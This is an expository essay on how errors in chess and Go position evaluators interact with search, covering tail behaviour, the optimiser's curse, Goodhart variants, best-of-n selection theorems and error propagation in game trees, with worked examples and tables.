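# Light-tailed noise or rare large mistakes: the errors of Go and chess evaluators and what search does with them

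## How game engines judge positions, and what counts as an error

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess or Go. Nearly every strong engine has two parts: an evaluator, which returns a number estimating how good a position is for one of the players, and a search procedure, which tries out possible continuations and collects the evaluator's numbers for the resulting positions. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) credits Alan Turing with proposing this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it when beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In current engines the evaluator is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that developers fit to the results of many games.

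No such network judges every position correctly, but the engine still picks the move that leads to the highest scores. It therefore optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A position can get a top score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and a search that covers more positions is more likely to find an overrated one. By this reasoning, an engine given enough search time might start to play worse.

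In practice, engines play better with more time to search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network with 6.32 million weights and tested one fixed copy of it at different amounts of search, in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a version of the best-known open-source chess engine. Ratings are in Elo points, where a player 200 points ahead can expect to score about 76%. Without search, the network played its raw move suggestions and rated 1,658. With 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 searches per move, it rated 2,456, 2,925, 3,114 and 3,251. Part of the first gain comes from using the evaluator at all, since the network doesn't use it without search. Between 100 and 100,000 searches, the rating rose by 795 points with the same weights and the same evaluator errors.

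The gains shrink, from 469 Elo points for the first tenfold increase after 100 searches to 189 for the second and 137 for the third. In a hobbyist's test of more than 110,000 matches, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the benefit of each doubling of nodes also falls until the curve is almost flat. This flattening is weak evidence that search has begun to find the evaluator's mistakes, because strong engines draw most of their games against each other and draws compress the Elo scale, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

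### What the evaluator's number means

Older chess engines counted in pawns. Programmers listed features of a position (material, mobility, the safety of the king), gave each a weight and added them up. Silver and colleagues replaced this with a network in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its evaluator returns a number *v* that approximates the expected result *z*:

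$$v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s], \qquad z \in \{-1, 0, +1\},$$

where *s* is the position and *z* is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)², the squared gap between forecast and result. The forecast that makes this gap smallest over many games is the average result. So the output is a statement about how games from positions like this one tend to end when the engine plays both sides.

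KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way, but it predicts only a win or a loss because draws are rare in Go. Wu (2020), who wrote the program, describes the training signal in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* as "only one noisy binary result per entire game". His main run produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games, so an average of about 57 positions shared each result. Each result gives the network little information about any one position, so the network has to pool evidence across similar positions. This works well for kinds of position that are common in self-play, but probably badly for kinds that almost never occur.

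Since July 2019 the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, have returned separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample output of 0.395, 0.324 and 0.281. Counting a draw as half a win gives an expected score of 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. (AlphaZero's *v* converts to this scale by adding one and halving.) The expected score alone cannot distinguish a dead draw from a wild position in which both sides are equally likely to win, since both score 0.5. In one drawn championship game Stockfish displayed 0.0, meaning equality, from move 22 onwards, while Leela's draw probability stayed below one half until about move 50.

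Stockfish still prints its score in pawns, but according to its documentation, +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning. Its developers fitted that conversion to games between two copies of Stockfish at a fixed time limit. They refitted it on 1 September 2026 using two million recent games, and the same position that had scored 0.78 then scored about 1.00, according to the change log at Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026).

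### Two ways to use the scores

Stockfish searches by minimax. It looks ahead some number of moves, scores the positions at the end, and passes the scores back, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the answer. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black can reach positions that the evaluator scores 0.7 or 0.3 for White; after B, 0.5 or 0.55. The minimax value of A is 0.3 and that of B is 0.5, so White plays B.

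AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which works with averages. Each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far, at every point taking the move *a* that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

*Q* is the average score of all the positions examined after that move, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts visits to the move, and *N*(*s*) counts visits to the position before it. *P* is the probability that the network's second output, the policy, gives to the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high *P* and few visits, and it shrinks as the move's visits accumulate. When the walk reaches a new position, the evaluator scores it, and the search includes that score in the average of every move on the path. When the search has used all its visits, the engine normally plays the move with the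 most visits.

In the example above, a plain average would put A at 0.5, which is far too high, but MCTS sends most of its visits to the reply that scores best for Black. If 90 of 100 visits go to the 0.3 position, A's average falls to 0.34, so with enough visits the average moves towards the minimax value. The two methods differ more in how they treat a single odd score, which an average dilutes but a maximum can pass up the tree unchanged.

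They also differ enormously in volume. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, and the Stockfish of the time about 70 million.

Both methods replace the evaluator's initial estimate of a move with its estimates of the positions that follow, or with the actual result where the game ends inside the tree. This is part of the answer to the puzzle. In Braun's example, the network rates a move that wins a pawn highest until search finds a dangerous reply. An error that search corrects this way does little harm, but a persistent error, one that remains when the engine also evaluates the positions reached by further moves, can do more.

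A forum post, *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, describes how evaluator errors could mislead AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. If a position is lost but the evaluator is unsure of that, moves that keep the loss hidden will score higher than moves that improve the real chances but reveal the weakness. The author offered this as an explanation for why AlphaGo played so much better with its policy network than without it, but doubted it. Commenters suggested instead that the policy network saves search effort by directing it to promising moves. The proposed mechanism is coherent, but whether it matters depends on how often evaluators make that sort of error.

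### Three meanings of the true value

An evaluation error is the evaluator's score minus the true value, so a positive error means the evaluator overrates the position. The true value can mean three different things, and a score can be right under one and badly wrong under another.

In Go, White gets points called komi as compensation for moving second, and a komi with a half point rules out a draw. Suppose an evaluator gives White 0.6 in a position from such a game.

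- **Perfect play.** If neither side ever errs, either White wins or Black does, so the true value is 1 or 0. The score of 0.6 is then off by −0.4 or by +0.6, and cannot be right.
- **The engine's own play.** Let the engine play itself a thousand times from the position, and suppose White wins 600 games. The error is zero.
- **A much deeper search.** Suppose a search with a million visits settles at 0.75. The error is −0.15.

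Go players regularly run into the difference between a position's result under perfect play and an engine's forecast of its own games. In the thread *Analyze mode win percentage doesn't start at 50% for even games?*, one contributor points out that with a half-point komi one side must win under perfect play, and another that the percentage is KataGo's estimate for a game against itself. In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, KataGo's author, who posts as lightvector, distinguishes perfect komi from the komi that is fairest in practice. For 19×19 under Japanese rules, he could not tell whether perfect komi is 6 or 7, and put the fairest at 6.5. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes openings where White appears to be ahead but KataGo still gives Black a 20–25% chance of winning, because the analysis has not established that White's advantage is enough to win. If it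 is enough, those percentages are errors of 0.20 to 0.25 by the standard of perfect play, though they may be good forecasts of what KataGo would score.

Comparison with perfect play gives the clearest definition of an error, but it is also the hardest standard to apply. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) calls computing perfect play hopeless for most chess positions, for both people and engines. The exceptions are positions with very few pieces, which programmers have solved completely and stored in tables called tablebases. The standard also counts reasonable uncertainty as error. If an engine scores a won position 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is off by half the scale, but this does little harm if it still finds the winning move.

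The network learns to predict the engine's own results, so comparing its predictions with those results is the fair test of whether training worked. But the results depend on the engine, the time limit and the opponent, and probabilities based on them can look absurd. When Stockfish began printing win and loss probabilities in 2020, users noticed that it gave White winning chances with only the two kings left on the board, which is a draw by rule. According to the thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* (2020), the probabilities came from the score and the move number alone, and Stockfish had won and lost many games after showing 0.00 late on. A worse problem arises when both copies of an engine misjudge the same kind of position, because neither may be able to exploit the mistake, and the results of self-play can then confirm the wrong score.

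Deeper search can check the evaluation of any position. KataGo's developers report that it has "some value blindness" in live play around one line in its Japanese-rules opening analysis, and the far larger search that built the opening book caught this. But the deeper search uses the same evaluator, so it exposes errors that disappear with further lookahead and can entirely miss those that persist.

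### Light tails, heavy tails and bounded scores

A histogram of an evaluator's errors on a very large number of positions has many small errors in the middle and fewer large ones towards the edges, which statisticians call the tails. Adult height has light tails because the curve drops steeply, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. The curve for wealth also falls quickly at first, but then it declines slowly over a long range, and a few people own thousands of times the average. Wealth therefore has heavy tails.

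Formally, an error *X* has a light (upper) tail if there are positive constants *C* and λ such that

$$P(X > t) \le C e^{-\lambda t}$$

for every *t*, so that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. If no such constants exist, the tail is heavy. For a normal distribution the chance of exceeding two standard deviations is about 1 in 44, four standard deviations 1 in 32,000, and six 1 in a billion. For a heavy tail such as *P*(*X* > *t*) = 1/*t*², the chances at 2, 4 and 6 are 1 in 4, 1 in 16 and 1 in 36.

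Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in this sense. The error always lies between −1 and +1, so the chance of exceeding any *t* above 1 is zero, and the errors meet the definition of a light tail however bad the evaluator is. The theorems on selection that distinguish light from heavy tails describe what happens as scores grow without limit, which bounded scores cannot do.

In practice, the important question is how often the evaluator is wrong by nearly its whole range, relative to the number of positions a search examines. If an evaluator makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, an error of 0.5 is ten standard deviations out, and no search will ever encounter one. A second evaluator might have the same noise but also score one position in 10,000 as an almost certain win when it is lost. Such false wins (lost or drawn positions with near-winning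 scores) add only about 4% to the mean squared error, so the two evaluators look nearly identical on an ordinary accuracy test. Yet 100 positions drawn at random have a 1% chance of including a false win. For 10,000 positions the chance is 63%, and 100,000 would contain about ten. An engine searching 70 million positions a second would encounter about 7,000 false wins every second.

These figures are only a rough guide, because search does not draw positions at random. It moves towards high scores, so it should reach more false wins than random sampling would. But a false win deep in the tree has no effect if the opponent has a good way to avoid it.

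### Regressional and extremal errors

Because search moves towards high scores, the location of an evaluator's errors matters as well as their size. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, expand Garrabrant's earlier classification of the ways optimising a proxy breaks its link with the goal. They call the goal *G* and the proxy *M*, and model optimisation as accepting only states where *M* is at least some threshold *c*. For an engine, a state is a position, *M* is the evaluator's score and *G* is the true value, so searching harder amounts to raising *c*.

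Regressional Goodhart is the case where the proxy equals the goal plus noise:

$$M = G + \mathrm{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

A position with a high score probably has both a high true value and an error in its favor, so it will probably turn out worse than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is mild, because in their model raising the threshold on the measure still raises the expected value of the goal. An engine whose errors were all of this sort would be overconfident but right to keep searching.

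In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy scores occur in unusual states where the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In *model insufficiency*, someone learns an approximate relationship from ordinary cases, and selection then favors cases where the approximation fails. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as with wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can handle. An evaluator that learned from self-play and then has to score positions self-play rarely produces is closer to model insufficiency. Manheim and Garrabrant also list causal Goodhart and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. The adversarial kind applies to games whenever an opponent knows what the evaluator gets wrong, as in the attack on KataGo.

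Regressional and extremal failure can each occur with light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors. Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the regressional case uses normal noise, but their verbal definition, that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, covers noise of any shape. Heavy-tailed errors that are unrelated to the position therefore still cause regressional failure, which may be severe. Extremal failure can come from small errors. For example, a chess evaluator might consistently overrate by 0.2 all blocked positions in which one side has an extra piece and no way through. Because these errors are all in the same direction, a search that favors extra material will keep choosing lines that lead to such positions.

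For an engine, the second distinction can matter more than the first. The evaluator that gives a false win once in 10,000 positions has the same histogram of errors whether those mistakes fall at random or all belong to one rare arrangement of stones. If they fall at random, almost all the positions one move further on get accurate scores, and a little more search corrects the error. If they all belong to one arrangement, it will usually still be on the board after the next couple of moves, so the engine makes the same mistake at every position it checks.

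## Choosing the highest estimate when errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed

Whatever else an engine does, at some point it compares scores and keeps the highest. The simplest version of that step has no board and no tree. A chooser has *n* candidates, sees a score for each, and takes the one that scores highest (best-of-*n*). For each candidate, write

$$U = V + X,$$

where *V* is the true value, *X* is the evaluation error, and *U* is the score, which serves as the proxy. The algebra is the same for all three meanings of the true value. In the examples below, a *V* that can only be 0 or 1 means the result under perfect play, and a *V* in between means the expected result of the engine's own play.

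### Normal errors

Suppose that a candidate's true value *V* and its error *X* are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the candidate's score *U* = *V* + *X* equals *t*, its expected true value is *t*/2, because *V* and *X* have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the total on average.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. Scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the best score among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6, and the true value of that candidate averages about 2.3. The evaluator overrates its pick by about 2.3 on average, but the pick is still very good, since only about one candidate in 90 has a true value that high. A perfect evaluator would pick a candidate worth 3.24 on average. With a million candidates, the best score averages 6.9 and the true value of that candidate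 averages 3.4. Looking at more candidates always helps, though the gains get smaller.

If the variances differ, the share of a high score that is real becomes

$$h^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of a selected parent's advantage reaches its offspring, to language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The pick's expected true advantage over an average candidate is *h*² times its measured advantage, where *h*² is the share of the variance in measurements that comes from true differences. The rest of the measured advantage is error. If the noise has three times the variance of the true values, *h*² is 1/4, and the best of 1,000 candidates measures about 6.5 standard deviations of the true values above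 average but is truly only about 1.6 above. Large normally distributed noise therefore makes search inefficient, but search still tends to pick better-than-average candidates.

The overstatement grows if the chooser acts only on results that look like improvements. If a change does harm of size *e* and the measurement noise is normal with standard deviation *e*, the error averages zero over all measurements but 1.53*e* over those that make the change look beneficial.

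### The optimiser's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper in the journal *Management Science*. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. A short proof appears in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let *i*\* be the option with the highest estimate and *i*′ the option that is truly best. Then

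$$U_{i^*}-V_{i^*} \;\ge\; U_{i^*}-V_{i'} \;\ge\; U_{i'}-V_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than *i*′, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *i*\*. The identity of *i*′ doesn't depend on the estimates, so its error averages zero, and the error of the chosen option must average zero or more. The proof doesn't use the shape of the errors, so the curse applies to both light and heavy tails, but how much harm it does differs between them.

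For options of equal true value with independent normal errors, the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the noise with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Equal options are the worst case, because clear differences make it harder for noise to change the order. The 2006 paper also gave figures for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, but they came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in their *Correction to* the paper. With Δ equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the expected overestimate is 0.54 (previously 0.22), and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 (previously 0.05) and 92%. An engine with one clearly winning move will therefore hardly overstate its prospects. In a quiet position with ten moves of about equal worth, it will overstate them by around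 one and a half standard deviations, but its choice loses almost nothing.

Shared errors do less damage than independent ones. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. In Go, if an evaluator misjudges a group of stones by the same amount after every candidate move, the engine's forecast is wrong but its choice of move is unaffected.

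Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and chooses the option with the highest resulting average. If the prior and the noise model are right, the chosen option is worth, on average, what the chooser expects. In the normal example this halves every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. The remedy changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distributions. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar article from 2007, points out that both that article and Smith and Winkler's use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which all the estimates together help to determine the prior. This works for the typical spread of the estimates, but a modest sample gives little information about a kind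 of error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

### Why a large sum can mean two different things

Heights are light-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably about 2.1 metres tall. Fortunes are heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of two billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

With normal *V* and *X*, a score of 6 can arise as 3 + 3 or as 6 + 0. The density is proportional to *e*⁻⁹ for the even split and *e*⁻¹⁸ for the lopsided one, so the even split is about 8,000 times as likely. Each further unit reduces a normal variable's density by a larger factor than the last, so a large total is most likely to come from both parts. Part of a high score is therefore real value.

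Now suppose that both parts have the heavy tail *P*(*X* > *t*) = 1/*t*² for *t* ≥ 1, and the score is 100. The split 99 + 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as 50 + 50. Far out in a heavy tail, a slightly larger value is almost as likely, so one part makes up nearly the whole score. If the two tails are equally heavy, the large part is *V* half the time and *X* half the time, and the average *V* is still half the score. If the error has the heavier tail, the large part is almost always the error.

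In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove theorems about this contrast. Their main results concern training language models, but two of the theorems cover simple selection that keeps only candidates with *U* ≥ *t*. These two describe what happens to the average *V* of those candidates as *t* grows, assuming that *X* and *V* are independent.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It has three conditions:

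- *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential. For two independent draws of the error, the chance that their sum exceeds *x*, divided by the chance that a single draw does, tends to 2. In other words, the sum gets large in the same way that the fortune of two strangers does, because one of them is large. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
- The tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than that of *X*: for some *p* > 1, *t*ᵖ · *P*(*V* > *t*) / *P*(*X* > *t*) tends to 0.

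Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

Extreme selection ends with candidates that are, on average, no better than unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof divides the possible values of *V* into ranges. For ordinary values, the tail of *X* is so flat that an error large enough to pass the threshold is about equally likely whatever *V* is, so passing gives almost no information about *V*. Very negative values of *V* contribute almost nothing to the average. The remaining cases, in which both parts are moderately large or *V* reaches the threshold by itself, are too unlikely to affect it.

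Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. If *P*(*X* > *t* + 1) / *P*(*X* > *t*) tends to 0 and *V* has a finite mean and no upper bound, then the average *V* among selected candidates grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. For any level *c*, candidates with *V* above *c* + 1 need at least one unit less error to pass than candidates with *V* below *c*. Far out in the tail, an error one unit larger is far less likely, so the share of selected candidates with *V* below *c* tends to 0.

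The condition on *X* is stricter than the usual definition of a light tail. An exponential tail fails it, because each further unit divides the probability by the same factor. Suppose *V* is standard normal and *X* follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, with variance 1. As the score rises, the average *V* approaches √2, about 1.4, but never exceeds it, so selection still helps but its benefit levels off.

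Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-*n* with *n* up to 65,536, giving *V* twice the standard deviation of *X* wherever the error had a finite one. With normal errors, the selected option's *V* rose across the whole range. With lognormal errors or Student-t errors (from a bell-shaped family with heavy tails), it rose and then began to decline at an *n* between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six settings. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never improved *V*. In the lognormal and Student-t settings, a test that stopped at *n* = 50 would have shown only improvement.

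### Scores between 0 and 1

Neither theorem applies directly to a game, where scores and true values stay between 0 and 1, because Theorem 6 requires a *V* with no upper bound and Theorem 5 requires errors with no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem with language models, which accept only finitely many inputs. They treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

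*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to games because it assumes a bounded *V*, though its errors are still unbounded and independent. Suppose *V* is 0 or 1 with equal chance. With normal errors, the average true value of the candidate with the highest of *n* estimates approaches 1 as *n* grows. With Laplace errors of scale 0.5, it levels off at 0.88. With Student-t errors, it rises to a peak and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random candidate. The peak comes at an *n* of only 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). Changing the noise scale from 1 to 3 barely changes the best *n*.

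Another of their results requires no assumption about tails. Rank all candidates by score and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of those at quantile *u*, so that *u* = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of the others. The expected true value of the best of *n* is

$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As *n* grows, the weight *n u*ⁿ⁻¹ moves towards *u* = 1. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all picks come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that adding candidates can start to hurt only if *Q* decreases somewhere, and that in the limit only *Q* near *u* = 1 matters. For a game engine, it is therefore more practical to ask how many of the highest-scoring positions are really good than whether the errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

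Even one false win among the candidates can decide the pick. Suppose there are *n* candidates, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false win, with a score of 0.99 and a true value of 0. The rest are ordinary candidates, whose true values are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the evaluator adds normal noise with the same standard deviation to their scores. An ordinary candidate would need a score almost seven standard deviations above average to beat a false win, so if there is a false win, it will almost certainly be picked. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If there are none, the true value of the pick averages 0.5 plus 0.0354 times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws.

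| Candidates *n* | Chance that the pick is a false win | Average score of the pick | Average true value, without false wins | Average true value, with false wins |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.549 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.555 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.707 | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| 300 | 25.9% | 0.778 | 0.602 | 0.446 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.894 | 0.615 | 0.226 |
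| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.990 | 0.636 | 0.000 |

The chosen candidate's true value peaks at about 0.555 with between 25 and 30 candidates. By about 175 candidates it has fallen back to 0.5, no better than picking at random. The average score keeps rising throughout, so this is overoptimisation, even though these bounded errors count as light-tailed.

The peak comes early because each extra candidate improves the best ordinary pick by less, while its chance of being a false win stays the same. Around the 26th candidate, one more adds about 0.0006 to the value of the best ordinary pick, but its one-in-1,000 chance of losing about 0.57 cancels that gain. If false wins were ten times rarer, the peak would move to about 200 candidates and a true value of 0.585. If they made up more than about one candidate in 26, choosing the higher-rated of even two candidates would be worse than taking one at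 random.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same difference between rare and common errors by computing best-of-*n* exactly for a choice among five outputs. The average true reward before selection is 0.31. With one proxy, the reward rises to about 0.68 as *n* increases, then falls towards 0.10. With another, whose largest overestimate is for an output that was already common, the reward falls from the start.

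An ordinary accuracy test would again barely reveal the false wins, which raise the root-mean-square error only from 0.050 to 0.059. Testing the selection itself with a small *n* doesn't reveal much either. Gui and colleagues prove that mis-scoring a fraction δ of candidates, in whatever way, can change the result of best-of-*n* by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true values. For the table, this bound is 0.03 at *n* = 30, where the actual loss is 0.017. The errors have little effect until *n* approaches 1/δ, so a curve that rises up to some *n* may still fall at larger *n*.

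The example leaves out genuine wins. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a true win and also scores 0.99. A large search then finds ten true wins for every false one, and its pick is worth about 0.91 on average. False wins do the most harm when there are few real ones, as in a balanced or losing position. Genuine wins also make the Bayesian remedy harder to apply. A chooser who knew that every 0.99 was false would ignore such scores and keep improving, but a game engine that ignored them would miss its real wins.

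### When the error depends on the true value

At *n* = 10,000 in the table, the pick is worth 0, much less than a random candidate is worth on average. This couldn't happen if the errors were independent of the true value *V*, because a candidate with a higher *V* would then have at least as good a chance of getting the highest estimate. The false wins break independence because the error of +0.99 occurs only where *V* is 0.

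In games, an evaluator's error can't be independent of the true value *V* when *V* is the result under perfect play. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the error is zero or negative in a won position (*V* = 1) and zero or positive in a lost one (*V* = 0). The errors could have the same distribution in both cases only if they were all zero.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more general form of this objection when the theorems first appeared as forum posts. She welcomed the mathematics but thought it implausible that *V* and *X* would be independent. In her view, people worry about proxies because a proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary situations may be unrelated or even opposed to it elsewhere. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, she objected that the theorems model regressional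 Goodhart, while the dangerous cases are extremal.

In the discussion, the authors agreed that independence was a strong assumption. They had set out to study the regressional case, but one of them wrote that the extremal case was probably more important overall. Another expected similar theorems to hold under weaker conditions. One suggestion was that the error might only need to be light-tailed at every fixed value of *V*.

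Their later counterexample shows that this is not enough. Let *V* be standard normal. When *V* lies between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise let it be exactly 0. The score is then unbiased at every true value, and its errors are light-tailed everywhere. This evaluator improves on one with independent errors of variance 4, because it scores the extreme candidates perfectly and the rest equally well. With independent errors, the expected *V* at a score of *t* would be *t*/5, which grows without limit, but with the improved evaluator it stops growing. About one candidate in 800 reaches a score of 6 because of noise, while only one in a billion has a true value of at least 6, so nearly every high score belongs to a mediocre candidate.

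Kwa and colleagues state that the expected *V* tends to 0 in this example, but it tends to 1. The mistake doesn't affect their point. Within the noisy band, a candidate with *V* = 1 needs a smaller error to pass a threshold than one with *V* = 0, and at high thresholds this difference determines which candidates pass. The expected *V* is about 0.4 at a threshold of 6 and about 0.9 at a threshold of 50. It is still bounded, whereas independence would have made it infinite. If the noisy band ran from −3 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, and hard selection would do worse than picking at random.

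Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded true values. If the noise is normal but its standard deviation depends on the true value, then as *n* grows, the true value of the highest-scoring of *n* candidates tends to whichever value has the noisiest scores. In their simulations, true values were spread evenly around 0 and the noise was largest for the worst candidates. In four of six settings, the chosen candidate's true value clearly rose and then fell by *n* = 512, and in the worst setting it ended below random choice. This happened in one setting even though the score had a rank accuracy of 0.83, a measure of how often it puts the better candidate first. So an evaluator that judges bad positions less reliably than good ones is a risk even if its errors look normally distributed.

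*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm, and links the difference to the tail of the error. It assumes independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases.

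In the first, *V* and *X* are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, where *a* is larger than *b*. Above a high threshold *m*, the average *V* is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

so it grows with the threshold for any allowed covariance. Among the selected candidates the correlation between score and true value tends to 0, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign form of the law, since the goal still improves. The result depends on the condition *a* > *b*, which keeps *a* + *c* positive. If the error varies more than the true value and is strongly opposed to it, *a* + *c* can be negative, and selection then lowers *V*. But *a* + *c* is also the covariance between score and true value, so such a proxy would point the wrong way among ordinary candidates too, and any basic test would expose it. Joint normality can't represent a proxy that works well in ordinary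 cases and fails only at the top, which is what Kosoy was worried about.

In the second case, selecting for high estimates can lower the average true value. The true value *V* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when *V* is small. Among estimates above a high threshold *m*, the average *V* is about (η/*m*)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and *b* sets how quickly the tail falls. (This *b* is unrelated to the variance above.) With η = 1 and *b* = 3, a threshold of 100 gives an average *V* of 0.0001, compared with 1 before selection. With the lighter tail *b* = 5, the average is 0.00000001. The lighter tail lowers the average more because, in this construction, a very large error then requires an even smaller *V*.

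Majka and El-Mhamdi built this distribution to make a point, and nothing suggests that real evaluators behave like it. But it shows that when errors depend on true values, the tail of the errors alone doesn't determine whether choosing the highest estimate is safe. A chess or Go evaluator with rare, large errors might be safe if those errors fall on winning positions, and one with smaller errors might be dangerous if they all overrate lost positions.

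## How errors spread or cancel inside a game tree

With best-of-*n*, one false win among the candidates can decide the pick, because the choice is the last step. In a game, the opponent moves next and can avoid a position that the evaluator wrongly scores as won for the engine. The engine can also check a score by evaluating the positions that follow. How much this helps depends on how many good replies the opponent has and whether the evaluator makes the same mistake again a move or two later. In the game trees below, a position's true value is its result under perfect play.

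### Two plies from a lost position

Suppose White is to move in a lost position and has 10 legal moves. After each of them, Black has *k* replies that keep the win, and every other reply gives it up. The evaluator's only error is to score one in 1,000 of White's lost positions as a win for White, and these errors are independent. If the engine evaluates the current position without searching, it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

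Now let the engine search two plies (a ply is one move by one side) and pass the scores back by minimax. A White move looks winning only if all *k* of Black's good replies lead to false wins, which has a probability of 0.001ᵏ. White needs only one such move among the 10, so the searched score is wrong with probability

$$1-(1-0.001^k)^{10}.$$

With one good reply per move, this is about 1%, ten times the error rate without search. With two good replies it is about 0.001%, a hundred times lower than without search. Deeper searches repeat the calculation, each time starting from the previous error rate:

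| Plies searched | One good reply | Two good replies | Errors that persist |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.1% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 0.1% |

The first column of results matches the chance of picking a false win in best-of-*n* with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. If Black has only one good reply to each move, Black can't avoid a false win behind that reply, and the tree is just a long list of candidates for White. If Black has two good replies, both must lead to false wins for the error to survive. In general, with *b* moves for White, *k* good replies to each and a false-win rate of *q*, two plies of search multiply the error rate by about *b q*ᵏ⁻¹. With 10 moves and two good replies, search therefore reduces the error rate as long as the evaluator gives false wins in fewer than about one in ten lost positions.

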